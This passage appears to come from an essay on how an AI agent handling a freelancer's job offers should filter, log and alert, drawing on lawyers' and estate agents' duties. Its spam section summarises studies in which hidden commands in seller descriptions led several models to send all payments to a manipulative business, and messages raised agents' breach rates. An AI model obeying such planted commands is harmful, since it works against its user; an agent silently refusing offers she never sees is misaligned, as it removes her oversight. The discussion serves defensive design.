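The contract would have paid her $13,500 more. On money alone, she should refuse it only if she expects to be busy on more than 81 of the 90 days. She probably set her minimum with two-day jobs in mind and never considered a contract without the unpaid gaps between them.

A literal reading of Comment 2 would excuse a lawyer who did the same. The older wording in Kansas and North Dakota might not, because an instruction about daily rates doesn't make it clear that she would refuse $40,500.

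The agent could handle her offers in three ways. Suppose that 30 of the 200 meet her minimum and that she needs two minutes to read each offer. In the third way, the agent alerts her to an offer below the minimum if it is worth more than $10,000 in total, or if it expires within two days and pays at least $425 a day. Eight offers meet one of those conditions.

| Design | Offers she reads | Her time | The $40,500 offer |
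|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | She sees it, if she is still reading carefully |
| Filter silently | 30 | 1 hour | She never learns of it |
| Filter with a log and alerts | 38 | 1 hour 16 minutes | She sees it before the agent answers |

Reporting everything takes her 5 hours 40 minutes longer than silent filtering. If she values an eight-hour day at $500, the extra time costs her about $354. Full reporting would be worth that if she otherwise had more than about a 2.6% chance of missing a contract worth an extra $13,500. A better argument against full reporting than the time it takes is that a person who has just read 150 useless offers may delete the next one without noticing that it lasts 90 days.

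The alerts take her 16 minutes, worth about $17, and direct her attention to the right offer. They only work if the agent waits for her answer before declining. It could tell the client that it has forwarded the offer to her and, if the deadline is close, ask for more time. If she doesn't answer, the offer lapses, because her instruction doesn't allow the agent to accept $450.

The log covers the other 162 offers. For each one, it should include the original message, the time it arrived, any deadline, the agent's reply and the instruction it applied. She can use the log to check the agent's work and her own instruction, though it can't bring back a client who has hired somebody else. If she finds that the agent refused forty offers between $450 and $499, her minimum may be too high for the market.

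This design is an inference from the duties of lawyers and estate agents, and the thresholds are only examples. A freelancer who takes mostly long contracts would need a threshold above $10,000, or nearly every offer would trigger an alert.

### Overload

A lawyer may receive a handful of offers in a case, but an AI agent may receive hundreds in a month. Anthropic says that when a task requires dozens of actions, repeated requests for approval cause friction and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its programming agent, Claude Code, therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves the whole plan before the agent starts and can still intervene later. Similarly, the freelancer could approve rules for declining offers instead of reviewing each refusal.

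Liu's *SovereignPA-Bench* suggests that an agent can be faithful without asking its user many unnecessary questions. He counted a question as necessary only if the user's preference was open or her own rules required the agent to ask. Across the 17 models, those that served the user better tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a rank correlation of −0.67). A simple rule-based program got every booking right without asking any unnecessary questions, while another that asked before every step was just as accurate but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. But Liu knew in advance which questions were necessary. The freelancer's agent has to guess whether she would care about a 90-day contract, and some of its alerts will waste her time.

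### Spam and manipulation

A settlement offer comes from a known opponent, who usually has to pay a lawyer to make it, but almost anyone can send an AI agent an offer for free. If the freelancer's agent alerted her to every offer above $10,000, spammers would soon offer 90 days of work in every message. A duty to report every offer immediately would require the agent to interrupt her with these messages.

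Offers can also contain attempts to manipulate the agent. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put false credentials, fake reviews and hidden commands in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the commands often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all their payments to the manipulative business. In *Faithful Delegates?*, commands hidden in the other side's messages raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points. Allouah and colleagues tested a subtler method. They had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and a single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

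These are good reasons to filter, and they make a strict version of the lawyer's duty unsuitable for open inboxes. But the agent should still keep a record of what it filters, because a spam filter can catch genuine offers. The agent could log suspicious offers without alerting the user, limit how many alerts one sender can trigger, and ask unknown clients to verify their identity before it alerts the user to their offers. The sender of a serious offer might also have a right to confirmation that the user has received it, as buyers' brokers do under the Realtors' Code. That right would have to be limited to verified senders, or spammers could use it to find out which inboxes are active. These safeguards are all inferences, and they would need to be tested to see whether they keep out more spam than real work.

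### Users who don't want to look

Some people use an agent so that they don't have to see the options, and they may be right to leave the decisions to it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI system that acted as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. People seemed to do better when they delegated, although the evidence was only suggestive. The AI's proposals created more joint value than the players' own, but players who received them as advice often changed or ignored them.

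A freelancer who reviews every refusal might likewise overrule good ones. But that experiment's gains came from letting the AI make proposals without interference, which is different from letting it secretly refuse other people's offers. The players also chose on each turn whether to use the AI, so they knew what they were giving up.

Users should be able to turn the alerts off, just as the Realtors' Code lets sellers waive their right to see offers. The agent could first show the user some offers it would have declined, so that she isn't waiving something she has never thought about. It should keep the log even if she turns the alerts off. The log takes none of her attention until she opens it, and if she runs short of work, she can see what the agent has been refusing.
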